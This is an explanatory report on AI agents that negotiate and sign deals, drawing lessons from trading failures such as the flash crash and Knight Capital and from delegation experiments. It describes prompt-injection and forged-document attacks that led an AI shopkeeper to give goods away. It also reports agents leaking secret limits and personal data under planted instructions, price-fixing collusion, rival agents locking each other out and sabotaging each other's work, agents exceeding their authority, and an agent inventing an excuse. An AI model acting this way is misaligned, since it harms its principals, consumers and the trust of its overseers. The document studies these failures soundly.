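At 2:32 that afternoon, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. Its program aimed to sell at 9% of the market's trading volume in the previous minute, "without regard to price or time", according to the official report by staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010).

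Heavy trading usually means that a seller can find buyers, but it was an unreliable sign that afternoon because some of the volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and resell within moments. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, so a program with a fixed target of 9% of volume would sell nearly eight times as fast. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the buy orders waiting in the market had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day.

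The price of the futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes. Then the Chicago exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, and the price began to recover, but many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities went through at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some were at a penny and others at $100,000, according to the official report. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 1,000 points in minutes, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

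The selling program followed its instructions, which specified what to sell, how much in total and how fast, but set no minimum price. A minimum price would have stopped the selling as the market fell, whereas a check on quantity alone would have let every order through.

The five-second pause was too short for anyone to review anything. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend wider use of short pauses, which they argue work by stopping traders from racing to deal ahead of one another, so that offers to buy can build up before trading restarts. They find that high-frequency traders didn't cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last few orders at each price before slower traders could.

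### Undoing a trade

After the market closed, exchanges cancelled the 20,000 extreme trades. This protected people who had sold good shares for pennies, but it hurt some of the buyers. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 shares at $15 during the crash, down from $40, and sells them minutes later at $38. The exchange cancels the purchase, which was 62.5% below the earlier price, but not the sale, which was only 5% below. The trader must now buy 1,000 shares to deliver, and if they cost $40 again, an apparent profit of $23,000 becomes a loss of $2,000.

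*SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (Misunderstood Finance, 2010) reprints the official report's lessons, which include the uncertainty over which trades the exchanges would break. Traders who expect their purchases to be cancelled have a reason to stay out of a falling market, when buyers are most needed.

Exchanges already had a common standard for cancelling trades, approved by the SEC in October 2009. Hedgeweek's *SEC approves new exchange rules breaking erroneous trades* explains that they could cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price was far enough from the market price. In September 2010 the SEC approved changes that gave exchanges less room to depart from the standard and set uniform treatment for events involving twenty or more securities. An exchange needs such a rule in place before it cancels trades. The cryptocurrency platform Quoine lost in court after it reversed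 trades that were final under its own terms.

Exchanges also came to rely more on prevention. From June 2010 they paused trading in a share for five minutes after a 10% move. They then introduced price bands, which follow a share's recent average price and block trades outside them. The SEC agreed in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; Cboe BZX Exchange, Inc.; Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2022) that trades inside the bands during normal hours would stand, with a few exceptions, such as when a newly listed share had the wrong reference price. Market participants had asked for that certainty. Alder and Birch would face a similar choice, since a generous right to undo mistakes would leave each company less sure that the other's delay was real.

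### What the market access rule requires

Six months after the flash crash, the SEC adopted *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), usually called the market access rule. It covers brokers that send orders directly to an exchange, including those that let customers trade through their connection. The SEC staff's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) explains the main duties.

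- The broker must block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total set in advance.
- It must reject orders whose price or size is unreasonable, and orders that appear to be duplicates.
- Only authorised people may use the trading system, and surveillance staff must receive immediate reports of completed trades.
- The broker must keep direct and exclusive control of the financial limits. A customer can't adjust its own, even if it belongs to the same corporate group.
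- At least once a year the broker must review whether the controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule.

The SEC lets each broker set its own limits, but the broker must be able to show why it chose a limit and how that limit reduces its possible losses. A broker may use software from an exchange or another supplier, but it can't rely only on the supplier's assurance that the software works.

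The guidance also matches the speed of the check to the speed of the trade. If a person takes an order by telephone, writes it on paper and trades it by hand, a person may do the checking. If any electronic system helps carry out the trade, the checks must be automatic. By the same reasoning, a director could supervise a delegate that bargains for a week, but a delegate that closes a deal in seconds needs automatic limits.

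### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, a large American broker, was already subject to the rule when its software lost more than $460 million in one morning. The SEC (2013) traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved a piece of code in the program that routed customers' orders to exchanges and broke an old function that it no longer used but had never deleted. In late July 2012, Knight installed new code to join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders.

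Knight Capital installed the new code on seven servers but not on an eighth, according to the SEC order quoted in Varma's *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure*. Knight had reused an old software flag to mark the new orders. On the eighth server, that flag still switched on a broken function that could no longer detect when an order was complete, so the server kept buying and selling.

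In the first 45 minutes of trading, Knight sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares and was left with several billion dollars of unwanted positions. Its eventual loss was more than $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

The SEC found that Knight lacked a simple control, a comparison of the orders leaving its router with the orders entering it. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but the router never received that information. Knight also had financial limits, but it hadn't connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, so they couldn't cap the firm's total exposure. Alder's 60-day cap would fail in the same way if the gate didn't count every delay that Alder's delegate had agreed to.

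Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automated emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. If Alder's boards receive notice of a 21-day delay in a message that looks like all the others, their 24-hour window could also pass without anyone acting.

The right to cancel erroneous trades does little for this kind of mistake, because it covers trades at the wrong price and Knight's main error was the quantity. Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the market access rule. The SEC said that Knight, in reviewing its safeguards, had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, and had given too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

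Firms still make related mistakes. The *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) from FINRA, the body that supervises American brokers, describes firms that rely on several control systems without considering the total across them. Others exempt some types of order from their price checks, or raise a limit for the day without ensuring that it returns to normal afterwards. FINRA recommends hard blocks, which stop an order outright. For soft blocks, which hold an order until an employee releases it, FINRA recommends that the employee record a reason and that a supervisor separately review it, which would make careless approvals easier to find.

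### Walmart's supplier negotiations

Procurement is a closer match for the bakery and its mill, because the two sides bargain over several terms and usually want to deal with each other again. Walmart has so many supplier contracts that its staff struggle to renegotiate them all, according to Chain Store Age. Walmart therefore tried a chatbot from Pactum, a company that sells automated negotiation. The chatbot bargained for Walmart, while people represented the suppliers.

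Pactum's analysts begin each project by working out what different outcomes are worth to the client, which they call mapping the value function. Alder's board faced the same work with its 720 packages, but here the company selling the delegate helps. The chatbot then negotiates without further instructions, and the results go automatically into Walmart's records.

The best-known account of the pilot is *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations*, which Van Hoek and colleagues published in Harvard Business Review in 2022. One of them was a Walmart vice-president, according to *Understanding Walmart's Automated Supplier Negotiations*, so the study isn't fully independent. The table puts its figures beside later ones from Talking Logistics' *Negotiating With A Chatbot* (2023), ASCM's *AI powers procurement at Walmart*, FOX Business's *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with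 vendors* and Pactum's *Capture savings your team could never reach*.

| | Walmart's pilot in Canada | Walmart's later use | Pactum's customers generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | About 100 suppliers invited | 2,000 suppliers at once | Over 50,000 negotiations |
| Response | 64% of participants reached agreement | 68% of participants reached agreement | 63% of suppliers contacted began negotiating |
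| Average saving | 1.5% | 3% | Not given as a percentage |
| Time to agree | 11 days on average | Days, where it had taken weeks | One agreement in four within a day |
| Origin of the figures | Study with a Walmart co-author | Press reports, and Pactum for the scale | Pactum's own marketing |

Walmart reached agreement with 64% of the pilot's suppliers, more than three times the 20% it had hoped for. But it invited about 100 suppliers, so that represents at most about 64 agreements. Pactum's 63% is instead the share of suppliers who start talking, some of whom never sign.

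Negotiations in the pilot also took an average of 11 days, which is far from machine speed. ASCM reports that suppliers liked being able to consider offers at their own pace, and the chatbot had to wait while they did. Walmart gained mainly because one program could hold thousands of slow conversations at once. This supports the argument that AI delegates make small deals worth negotiating, but it is weak evidence for deals that close in seconds.

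It is also unclear how much of Walmart's saving was surplus, since a lower price moves money from the supplier to Walmart. The pilot extended payment terms to 35 days on average, and longer terms can leave the two sides worse off in total. If a supplier borrows at 12% a year and Walmart at 5%, delaying a $100,000 payment by ten days costs the supplier about $330 and saves Walmart about $140. The delay creates value only if the supplier gets something in return that is worth the difference of about $190, such as a longer contract.

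Suppliers' reactions were mostly favourable. More than 80% called the system straightforward, according to ASCM, and FOX Business reports that about three-quarters preferred it to a human negotiator. Thunderbird's *Pactum's AI contract negotiations*, a business-school teaching case on Walmart and the shipping company Maersk, also describes difficulty maintaining supplier relationships and meeting the need for personal contact. None of the figures compares the chatbot with human buyers handling similar suppliers, and many of these contracts would realistically not have been negotiated at all without it.

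Walmart has since moved further towards standing authority. Revilla and Saenz (2025), in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, draw on more than six years of research with companies. They report that Walmart's AI negotiates restocking terms for low-margin, frequently bought goods without human approval. At Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement. Vodafone used a semi-autonomous system for maintenance contracts, and people made the critical decisions.

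### Deals and failures in 2026

By July 2026, Walmart, Maersk and Vodafone were using AI negotiators at scale to make binding contracts, according to PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* (2026). Some of the three may still have required a manager's approval, which would make the contracts no less binding. Maersk's agreements still had a human approver when Revilla and Saenz described them a year earlier.

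Contracts between two AI agents are newer. In June 2026, the companies ClawBank and Shodai announced one in which the agents agreed on the work, price, deadlines and conditions for accepting the result. The agents signed it electronically and linked it to software that could carry out its terms. iProfesional's *Por primera vez, agentes de IA negociaron y firmaron un contrato* (2026) quotes ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, as saying that it wasn't a scripted demonstration and that the single goal he set was to find another legal entity and buy or sell something.

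That goal leaves the subject, the price and the counterparty open. If it was the whole mandate, the only protection was any cap on the agent's money. ClawBank had also developed the agents, so the deal is weak evidence of how two agents would behave if their principals had opposing interests.

On 27 November, Osipov (2026) reported a cross-border deal between a Russian and an Indian agent, announced at the AI Journey conference, in *AI Journey. ИИ-агенты впервые заключили сделку*. Osipov calls it the first of its kind in Russia. The deal's importance depends on what people had settled beforehand, which is unclear from the announcement. If they had already chosen the product, the partner and a narrow price range, the agents had little left to negotiate.

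Anthropic put an AI agent called Claudius in charge of a shop in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, where nearly 70 journalists could talk to it. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) retells the newspaper's account from December 2025. The journalists twice convinced Claudius to cut every price to zero, first by appealing to its supposed communist roots and later with forged notes of a board meeting that had supposedly suspended the authority of Claudius's AI supervisor. Claudius also approved purchases of a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish, all of which the shop gave away. The shop ended with a loss of more than $1,000.

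The AI supervisor didn't prevent this, because Claudius accepted a document as proof that the supervisor no longer had authority. A price floor in ordinary software would have blocked both rounds of free goods, whatever Claudius agreed to. The attacks took persistence but no technical skill, and a delegate that negotiates with thousands of counterparties will meet many persistent ones.

An agent can also exceed its authority without being attacked. In October 2026, OpenAI reported cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as wider permission than they had been given. FINRA had already warned that agents may act beyond their user's "actual or intended scope and authority". It found that its member firms most often used generative AI to summarise documents and extract information, which is closer to level 1.

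### What rival developers and states would lack

Machine-speed agreements have worked best where the terms are standard, the stakes are small or capped, someone other than the delegate enforces the limits, and people can reverse errors or compensate for them. An agreement between rival AI developers would have few of these protections at the start, and an agreement between states would have even fewer.

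Alder and Birch could create standard terms, but only after people had negotiated what counts as a release. A pause in training would be harder for Northland and Southland, because they would need a common definition of a training run and some way to check each other's data centres. Two share traders don't need to inspect each other, because the exchange records the trade and other institutions make sure that shares and money change hands.

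The stakes are harder to cap than in trading, where a broker can limit its exposure in dollars. Alder's limit counts days, but the importance of a day can change suddenly, and a state has no comparable measure of what it loses by falling behind in a military technology.

Developers could regain some outside enforcement by paying an independent company to run both gates and hold a deposit from each side, much as a wallet provider checks payments under AP2. Courts could also award damages for a breach. States have no regulator above them with comparable power. Northland could ask a neutral body to operate its gate, but it could then withdraw its consent, as the House of Representatives did when it suspended its own timetable for the Colombia agreement.

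The largest difference from trading is probably that some errors can't be undone. An exchange can return the shares to one side and the money to the other. If Birch breaks the agreement and releases its model, nobody can give Alder back the 12 days it lost, and if Birch has published the model for anyone to download, nobody can recall it. A trading halt is also a poor model for pausing negotiations, because it stops everyone from trading the security at the same time, while halting talks between two delegates doesn't stop their companies from racing to release.

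Exchanges have also had far more practice. They ran their revised rules for cancelling trades as a pilot for 12 years, and learned from a very large number of trades before making the rules permanent. If Alder and Birch agreed to five 12-day delays every year, enough to reach their cap, they would make 60 agreements in 12 years.

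## Experiments on whether AI delegates get what their principals want

Researchers can have AI agents negotiate the same deal thousands of times before anyone relies on them, which provides some of the practice that Alder and Birch would lack. In experiments so far, delegates have been better at keeping to written numerical limits than at handling what their principals left unwritten or wanted kept secret.

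### A week of trading at Anthropic

In December 2025, 69 employees at Anthropic's San Francisco office let AI agents buy and sell their belongings for them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes the market, which ran for a week on the company's internal messaging system. Each employee first spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's model, what they wanted to sell and for how much, what they might buy, and how their agent should negotiate. These answers became the agent's instructions. Each agent had $100 to spend.

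After that, nobody could intervene, and no agent asked its principal to approve anything, so this was level 5 authority. The agents advertised items, haggled in ordinary English and closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000, or about $22 each. The employees then met and handed over the goods. On average, they rated the deals as fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic says in a footnote that it does not think agents should be deployed this way in the real world.

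One agent bought its principal the exact snowboard he already owned. It had correctly worked out what he liked but didn't know he had one. A price limit wouldn't prevent that kind of mistake, and a gate wouldn't have had the missing information either. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, apologised for a slow reply and blamed a house move it had made up. This did no harm, but a delegate that invented a fact about Alder's testing could mislead Birch.

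Anthropic ran four versions of the market without telling the participants. In two of them, including the one that counted, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead. Later Claude models are more capable than both.

People represented by Opus closed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku. When the same item sold in more than one version of the experiment, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for it on average, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12, so each gap was about a fifth of a typical price. The same two people traded the same broken folding bike for $38 when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did.

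The people who did worse didn't seem to notice. Participants rated deals made by the two models as equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the middle. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed version and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If nobody could tell the difference, at least 17 would still prefer Opus by chance about one time in six. With so few people, the test can't rule out that some noticed. They were also comparing whole bundles of goods, where a few dollars may matter less than which goods they got. But they saw all four sets of results side by side, while an ordinary user would see only one and have nothing to compare it with.

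Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no measurable difference. Sellers who gave this instruction got about $6 more per item, but almost all of that gap came from the higher asking prices they had named in their interviews.

### Five minutes about books

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) describes a more controlled market that the company ran next. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and had a short chat with Claude about what they liked to read. Their agents then traded books on an open floor. Each person also ranked ten books, and Anthropic compared that ranking with their agent's.

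The agents put 61% of the 45 possible pairs of the ten books in the same order as their principals did, compared with 50% expected by chance. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for a five-minute conversation, but an agent choosing between two books would still pick the one its principal liked less about two times in five.

The agents traded well with what they knew. The market fell short mostly because they lacked information about their principals, so a longer interview would have helped more than a more skilful negotiator with the same five minutes of notes. The bakery's delegate has an easier job because it buys the same product every week, and the owner can correct it after one bad delivery. A delegate that picks a single book, or settles a single long delay with Birch, has no later deal in which to apply a correction.

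### Limits written as numbers

Other researchers have measured how often delegates break limits that their principals did write down. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had AI buyers and sellers haggle over real products, including cars, electronics and houses, in simulated sales. The buyer's agent was told not to exceed a budget, and the seller's agent was told not to sell below an estimated wholesale cost. Each pair of models negotiated the prices of 50 products at five budgets, which ranged from 20% below wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

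| Model | Buyer exceeded its budget | Seller went below cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.4% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.2% | 0.7% |
| o3 | 2.7% | 0.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.8% | 7.9% |

Newer models have superseded all nine, but the results are still useful because they show that a model can bargain well without obeying its budget limit. The o3 model got the best prices overall but exceeded its budget more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. The table also understates how often buyers overspent on tight budgets, since every breach came from the three budgets below the retail price, where the limit got in the way of a deal.

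In the flour example, approving each purchase by hand is worthwhile only if more than about 6% of purchases are bad. By that threshold, the bakery's owner should check purchases made by a delegate running Qwen2.5-7B but not by one running o3. However, a gate would catch over-budget purchases at almost no cost, so these breaches are a better reason to use gates than to require approval.

Newer and stronger models do much better. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba in 9,840 supply-chain negotiations between a buyer and a seller. Only the buyer knows how much demand to expect, and the two have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. Liang and Xu compared the results with a game-theoretic equilibrium in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and updates those beliefs based on the other side's offers.

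The agents reached agreement 98.9% of the time and captured 95.4% of the possible surplus, before counting any cost of delay. But models in the weakest of three tiers accepted a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for the middle tier and zero for the flagship models. All the models had the profit formulas in their instructions, so they could have calculated the loss. Liang and Xu recommend that companies using weaker models have software verify the profit before a contract binds, another check a gate could run.

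The agents were also slower than the equilibrium, taking 2.98 rounds on average instead of 1.25. Under the model's assumption that each round of waiting shrinks the gains, the delay reduces the surplus by 21% to 34%. Liang and Xu treat this as a stress test, not an estimate of actual losses, which seems right because two programs can exchange another round of offers almost immediately. The losses would be real if a person had to approve every counter-offer.

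OpenAI has since released successors to the GPT-5 models in this study, so the results probably understate how well the best current delegates perform, at least when the limit is a number and nobody is trying to deceive them.

### Secrets and false messages

A delegate can stay within its spending limit and still reveal that limit to the other side. In the consumer-market experiments, several models sometimes paid more than the retail price when their budget allowed it. Zhu, Sun and colleagues read a sample of the conversations and found that the seller had often asked for the buyer's budget early on. The buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to do so unless necessary, and the seller raised its price to match. Buyers with large budgets also bargained less, tending to accept any price within budget. The average discount was nearly nine percentage points smaller at the highest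 budget than at the lowest.

So the ceiling in a mandate can affect the price even if the mill never learns it. If the bakery's owner writes only "at most £23", her delegate may treat £22.90 as a success. A target price would give it a lower figure to aim for.

In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) measured leaks in more detail with a benchmark called SovereignNegotiation-Bench. It runs 252 everyday situations, such as refunds, medical bills and flat deposits, against seven tactics by the other side. The agent's mandate has two thresholds. In a refund case, for example, the agent may accept $180 or more, must ask the principal about offers between $145 and $180, and may not accept less than $145. It also needs the principal's consent to share some documents. A simple program plays the principal and answers the agent's questions.

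Liu counts an episode as a faithful success if the agent reaches the right outcome without breaking its limit, exceeding its authority or giving away a secret. A fixed-rule program written for the benchmark achieved this in 92% of scenarios. The 17 language models Liu tested had success rates from 6% to 75%.

| Model | Faithful success | Agreed to terms below the limit | Skipped a required approval | Revealed the limit | Obeyed a planted instruction |
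|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 75% | 1% | 10% | 2% | 25% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 62% | 2% | 9% | 17% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50% | 5% | 4% | 33% | 35% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | 40% | 1% | 2% | 48% | 49% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 38% | 3% | 13% | 18% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 7% | 26% | 9% | 2% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3.5-30B | 6% | 3% | 20% | 80% | 40% |

The last column covers only the episodes in which the other side planted an instruction in its message. Every model except the tiny Qwen3.5-0.8B revealed its limit more often than it broke that limit. Across all 17 models, 48% of the agreements involved at least one breach. A principal who judged a delegate only by whether it closed deals would count all of those agreements as successes.

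In some episodes, the principal tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that followed, 13% met the old limit but not the new one. Alder could face the same problem if its board lowered the maximum delay while its delegate was negotiating with Birch's. A gate that reads the current mandate at signing would refuse those deals, even if the delegate was still using the old limit.

Revealing the limit led to worse deals. One agent told an internet provider that its client would take the dispute further unless they agreed on at least $145, and it got exactly $145. Liu tested the effect by adding a single sentence stating the limit to two models' opening messages. In cases where the models reached a deal both with and without the sentence, and hadn't already leaked the limit, the addition lowered their share of the available surplus by about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. But Liu's counterparty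 is a program that always exploits a disclosed limit to the full. Liu notes that today's language models often fail to do this, so the loss against an AI counterparty would probably be smaller for now.

Planted instructions did the most damage of any tactic that changed only the wording of the other side's messages, raising the share of episodes with a breach by 16 percentage points. Gemma-4-12B, for example, sent its principal's passport number and home address to a counterparty whose message included a fake compliance check. Invented deadlines and legal caps, which human negotiators have long used, had no measurable effect.

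Liu also put a check written in ordinary code around one model, Qwen3.5-9B. The check removed nearly all unauthorized agreements but none of the leaks, because it inspected binding actions and not messages. The gates that Alder and Birch use would also miss leaks in messages. Each company could keep its true limit inside the gate and give its delegate only a target, as Northland could with its limit on a pause. The delegate might then reject deals its principal would have liked. It could also still find the approximate limit by submitting forms until one passed, so the gate should report refusals to the board and never to the other side.

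Liu tested only open-weight models of up to 120 billion parameters and switched off or limited their step-by-step reasoning. The strongest commercial models may do better, and an experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) gives some reason to expect that. An agent chose routes using reports from four other agents, one of which sometimes lied. The false reports eventually contradicted the honest ones, so a careful agent could work out which source to ignore. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of Anthropic's Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5, a much stronger model, stayed near 85%.

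### Who has the better delegate

Weaker delegates also lost money in the consumer-market experiments, and sellers lost a larger percentage than buyers. Zhu, Sun and colleagues compared 39 negotiations that every pairing of models had completed. Against a DeepSeek-R1 seller, buyers using weaker models paid 1% to 2% more than a DeepSeek-R1 buyer did. The difference averaged as much as $30,000 because the goods included houses. Sellers using weaker models received 7% to 14% less when DeepSeek-R1 was buying.

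Project Deal and these figures both suggest using the strongest model available. But Anthropic tested only its own models, and this approach works less well across providers. Liang and Xu found that when both models came from the same family, the more capable one took the larger share. When a weaker GPT model replaced GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same GPT-5.2 seller, the buyer's share of the surplus fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. Between providers, the way each company's models tended to negotiate mattered more than capability. When two copies of the same model negotiated, the buyer's share averaged 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's flagship was very capable but kept only 27% of the surplus when it sold to another company's flagship, so a delegate that would serve the bakery well as a buyer might do badly as a seller for a mill.

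Patience had the largest effect on who got the surplus. Each agent's instructions included a number for how strongly to avoid delay, and these numbers accounted for 90% of the variation that the experiment introduced in the division. An impatient principal can still give its delegate a patient principal's number. This worked in the experiment because both agents knew both numbers and took them as given. A real counterpart would have no reason to believe an announcement of patience that an impatient principal could make just as easily, for the reasons Katz and Schelling gave about hidden contracts and reversible commitments.

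Giving everyone the same model does not necessarily put poor negotiators on level terms with good ones. Imas and colleagues (2025) held the model fixed and varied the people who instructed it. According to Liang and Xu, the results still varied substantially between principals, and delegation amplified the differences between them. Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) studied an open competition in which 286 people wrote instructions for agents that then held 182,812 negotiations. They found that the strategy in the instructions was a central driver of how well an agent did.

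This seems to contradict Anthropic's finding, in both of its markets, that the model mattered more than the instructions. The results probably differ because the instructions were very different. Project Deal's participants mostly added a sentence or two about manner, such as one man's request for an exasperated cowboy, while the competitors wrote whole strategies to win. Instructions can therefore matter a great deal if someone works on them. Companies will do that work more often than households, so a tenant whose delegate runs on the same model as the landlord's could still end up with the worse lease.

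### When many delegates meet

These experiments all test whether a delegate served its own principal, but a delegate can do that well and still leave everyone else worse off. Anthropic put between three and eight agents in a pricing game. Each sold the same product, had the same wholesale cost and tried to maximise its own profit. In theory, buyers go to the cheapest seller and competition pushes the price down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices.

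Anthropic then removed the channel, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny using the public list of offers. Anthropic classes this as collusion too, though matching alone doesn't prove it, since competition would also bring identical sellers to the same price. In an earlier experiment with simpler agents, *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), companies' agents divided a market for several products among themselves.

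A benchmark that measured only loyalty would give the price-fixing agents a perfect score, because their principals earned more. Alder and Birch have a specific reason to worry about price-fixing, because their delegates talk regularly and legitimately about release dates, and nothing on the standard form would reveal an understanding about prices reached in those talks. Complete logs of the conversations would expose an agreement like the one in the third round of Anthropic's game, but not coordination that came from each delegate watching the other company's price list.

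Agents that run on the same model also tend to make the same choice, even when they have many options. In one of Anthropic's tests, 30 agents started work on a game at the same time, and 18 of them gave their version of the code the same name. This gives some support to the worry that the delegates of 10,000 bakeries could all misread the same phrase. Similarity didn't help the agents cooperate. In a repeated game where each player can gain by betraying the others but all do better if they cooperate, they settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

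The most extreme result came when Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. The agents flooded the system with up to 30 requests a second, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests. Krier's streets could have the same problem on a busy evening if thousands of delegates bid for the same kerb space. Anthropic suggests a shared forum where agents can agree on rules, but says its success depends on the agents' instructions and the model.

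Separate agents can also fail to pool what they know. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four pointed to the wrong option, and each agent also held a private fact that pointed to the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly nearly every time. Groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so between 17% and 36% of the time. The agents all had the same goal, so dishonesty doesn't explain the errors. The result supports Forethought's neutral mediator, provided that the principals tell it the truth.

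Agents with conflicting instructions behaved worse. Anthropic asked three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. They quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They locked one another's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their code as someone else's. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which newer models have superseded, most runs ended by force or didn't end at all. With Mythos 5, 98% ended in a truce, though in some runs one agent first locked the others out and later let them back in. In many of the truces, the agents realized that their orders conflicted and asked for a person to intervene.

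The bakery's delegate would at least know that the mill's delegate exists and is seeking a different price. But if two departments of one company gave their delegates overlapping mandates, the delegates could easily end up like the three programmers. An escalation clause should therefore cover conflicts with another delegate's instructions as well as unusual offers.

### Cheap goods and friendly colleagues

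The average price in Project Deal was about $20, so participants had little to gain from writing an attack. They were also colleagues who would have to hand over the goods in person, and one told his agent that it was important to be thought of as nice. Anthropic itself says that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial.

*Project Vend* (Anthropic, 2025) describes how Anthropic's staff goaded Claudius, the AI shopkeeper that later gave away stock at the Wall Street Journal, into selling goods, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss in the company's lunchroom. They did this for fun, but a supplier with a £2 million contract at stake could pay a team to find messages that work on the buyer's model, testing them first on its own copy of that model.

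The studies by Zhu, Liang and Liu can test more hostile conditions, but their principals are formulas with no unstated wishes, so the studies can't detect mistakes such as buying a second snowboard for someone who wants only one. Project Deal and Project Swap had principals with real wants, but the goods were cheap. None of the experiments combined real wants with stakes high enough to attract a serious opponent, and none followed two companies that dealt with each other for years and had reputations to protect.

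Rare failures are also hard to measure. Even if all 9,840 of the supply-chain negotiations had used flagship models and none had gone wrong, the true failure rate could still be one in 3,300. Across a million truck fees, that would mean about 300 mistakes worth pennies each. For Alder's 40-day delay, that rate would be low enough to make the board's approval a waste of money, since with the earlier figures approval pays for itself only if more than 0.9% of deals are bad. But the board shouldn't rely on that rate yet, because the flagship models avoided losses they could calculate from formulas in their instructions, while Alder's losses would depend on what Birch was hiding and what the board had forgotten to write down.

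## Experiments on what human approval adds

Under the break-even rule, Alder's board would have to catch at least 22.5% of bad deals for its approval to be worth a 40-day delay. Approval can also do harm if people weaken or reject good deals. Recent experiments have measured both effects, mostly in games and software work.

### Trading chips with an adviser, a coach or a delegate

The most direct test is *Choose Your Agent*, in which Zhu and colleagues had 243 people bargain online in groups of three. Each player held chips of several colours, and the experimenters privately assigned each player a value for each colour. On each turn, one player proposed a swap, such as seven red chips for three green, and the other two privately accepted or declined. If both accepted, the proposer traded with one of them, picked at random. The game lasted nine turns, and players earned a bonus based on the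 value they gained.

Every group played three games in random order, with a different kind of AI help in each. The adviser suggested a move, which the player could change before sending. The coach commented on a move the player had already drafted. The delegate made the move for the player, who could not veto it. All three ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer Google models have since superseded. Players could choose not to use the AI on any turn, and nobody could see whether the others were using it.

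The study measured surplus as the group's total gain divided by the most it could have gained if everyone's values had been public. In an earlier study of the same game, 72 groups without AI captured 53.7% of that maximum. The table compares the new groups with those 72.

| Help available | Change in share of possible surplus | Players who would choose it next time |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | +0.6 points | 44% |
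| Coach | +2.6 points | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 points | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no AI. Only the delegate's gain was statistically significant (p = 0.033), and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10). So the most popular kind of help did almost nothing for the group, and players liked it much more than the delegate, which probably did help. Nobody had told the players that the AI was better at the game than people.

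Zhu and colleagues attribute the result to a "human filter". Trades that began with an AI offer created more joint surplus than those that began with a player's own offer, but players with an adviser or a coach often changed or ignored the AI's suggestions. They used the adviser for only 55% of their offers and altered 29% of the offers it suggested, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. The coach had even less influence. Only 30.5% of its users changed an offer after hearing from it, and players deciding whether to accept someone else's offer kept their first answer 96% of the time.

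The filter can't be the whole explanation, because players in the delegate games also made about half of their offers by hand. The next table gives the average joint surplus per accepted trade, in the game's units of value.

| | AI offers | Players' own offers |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser games | 3.20 | 2.68 |
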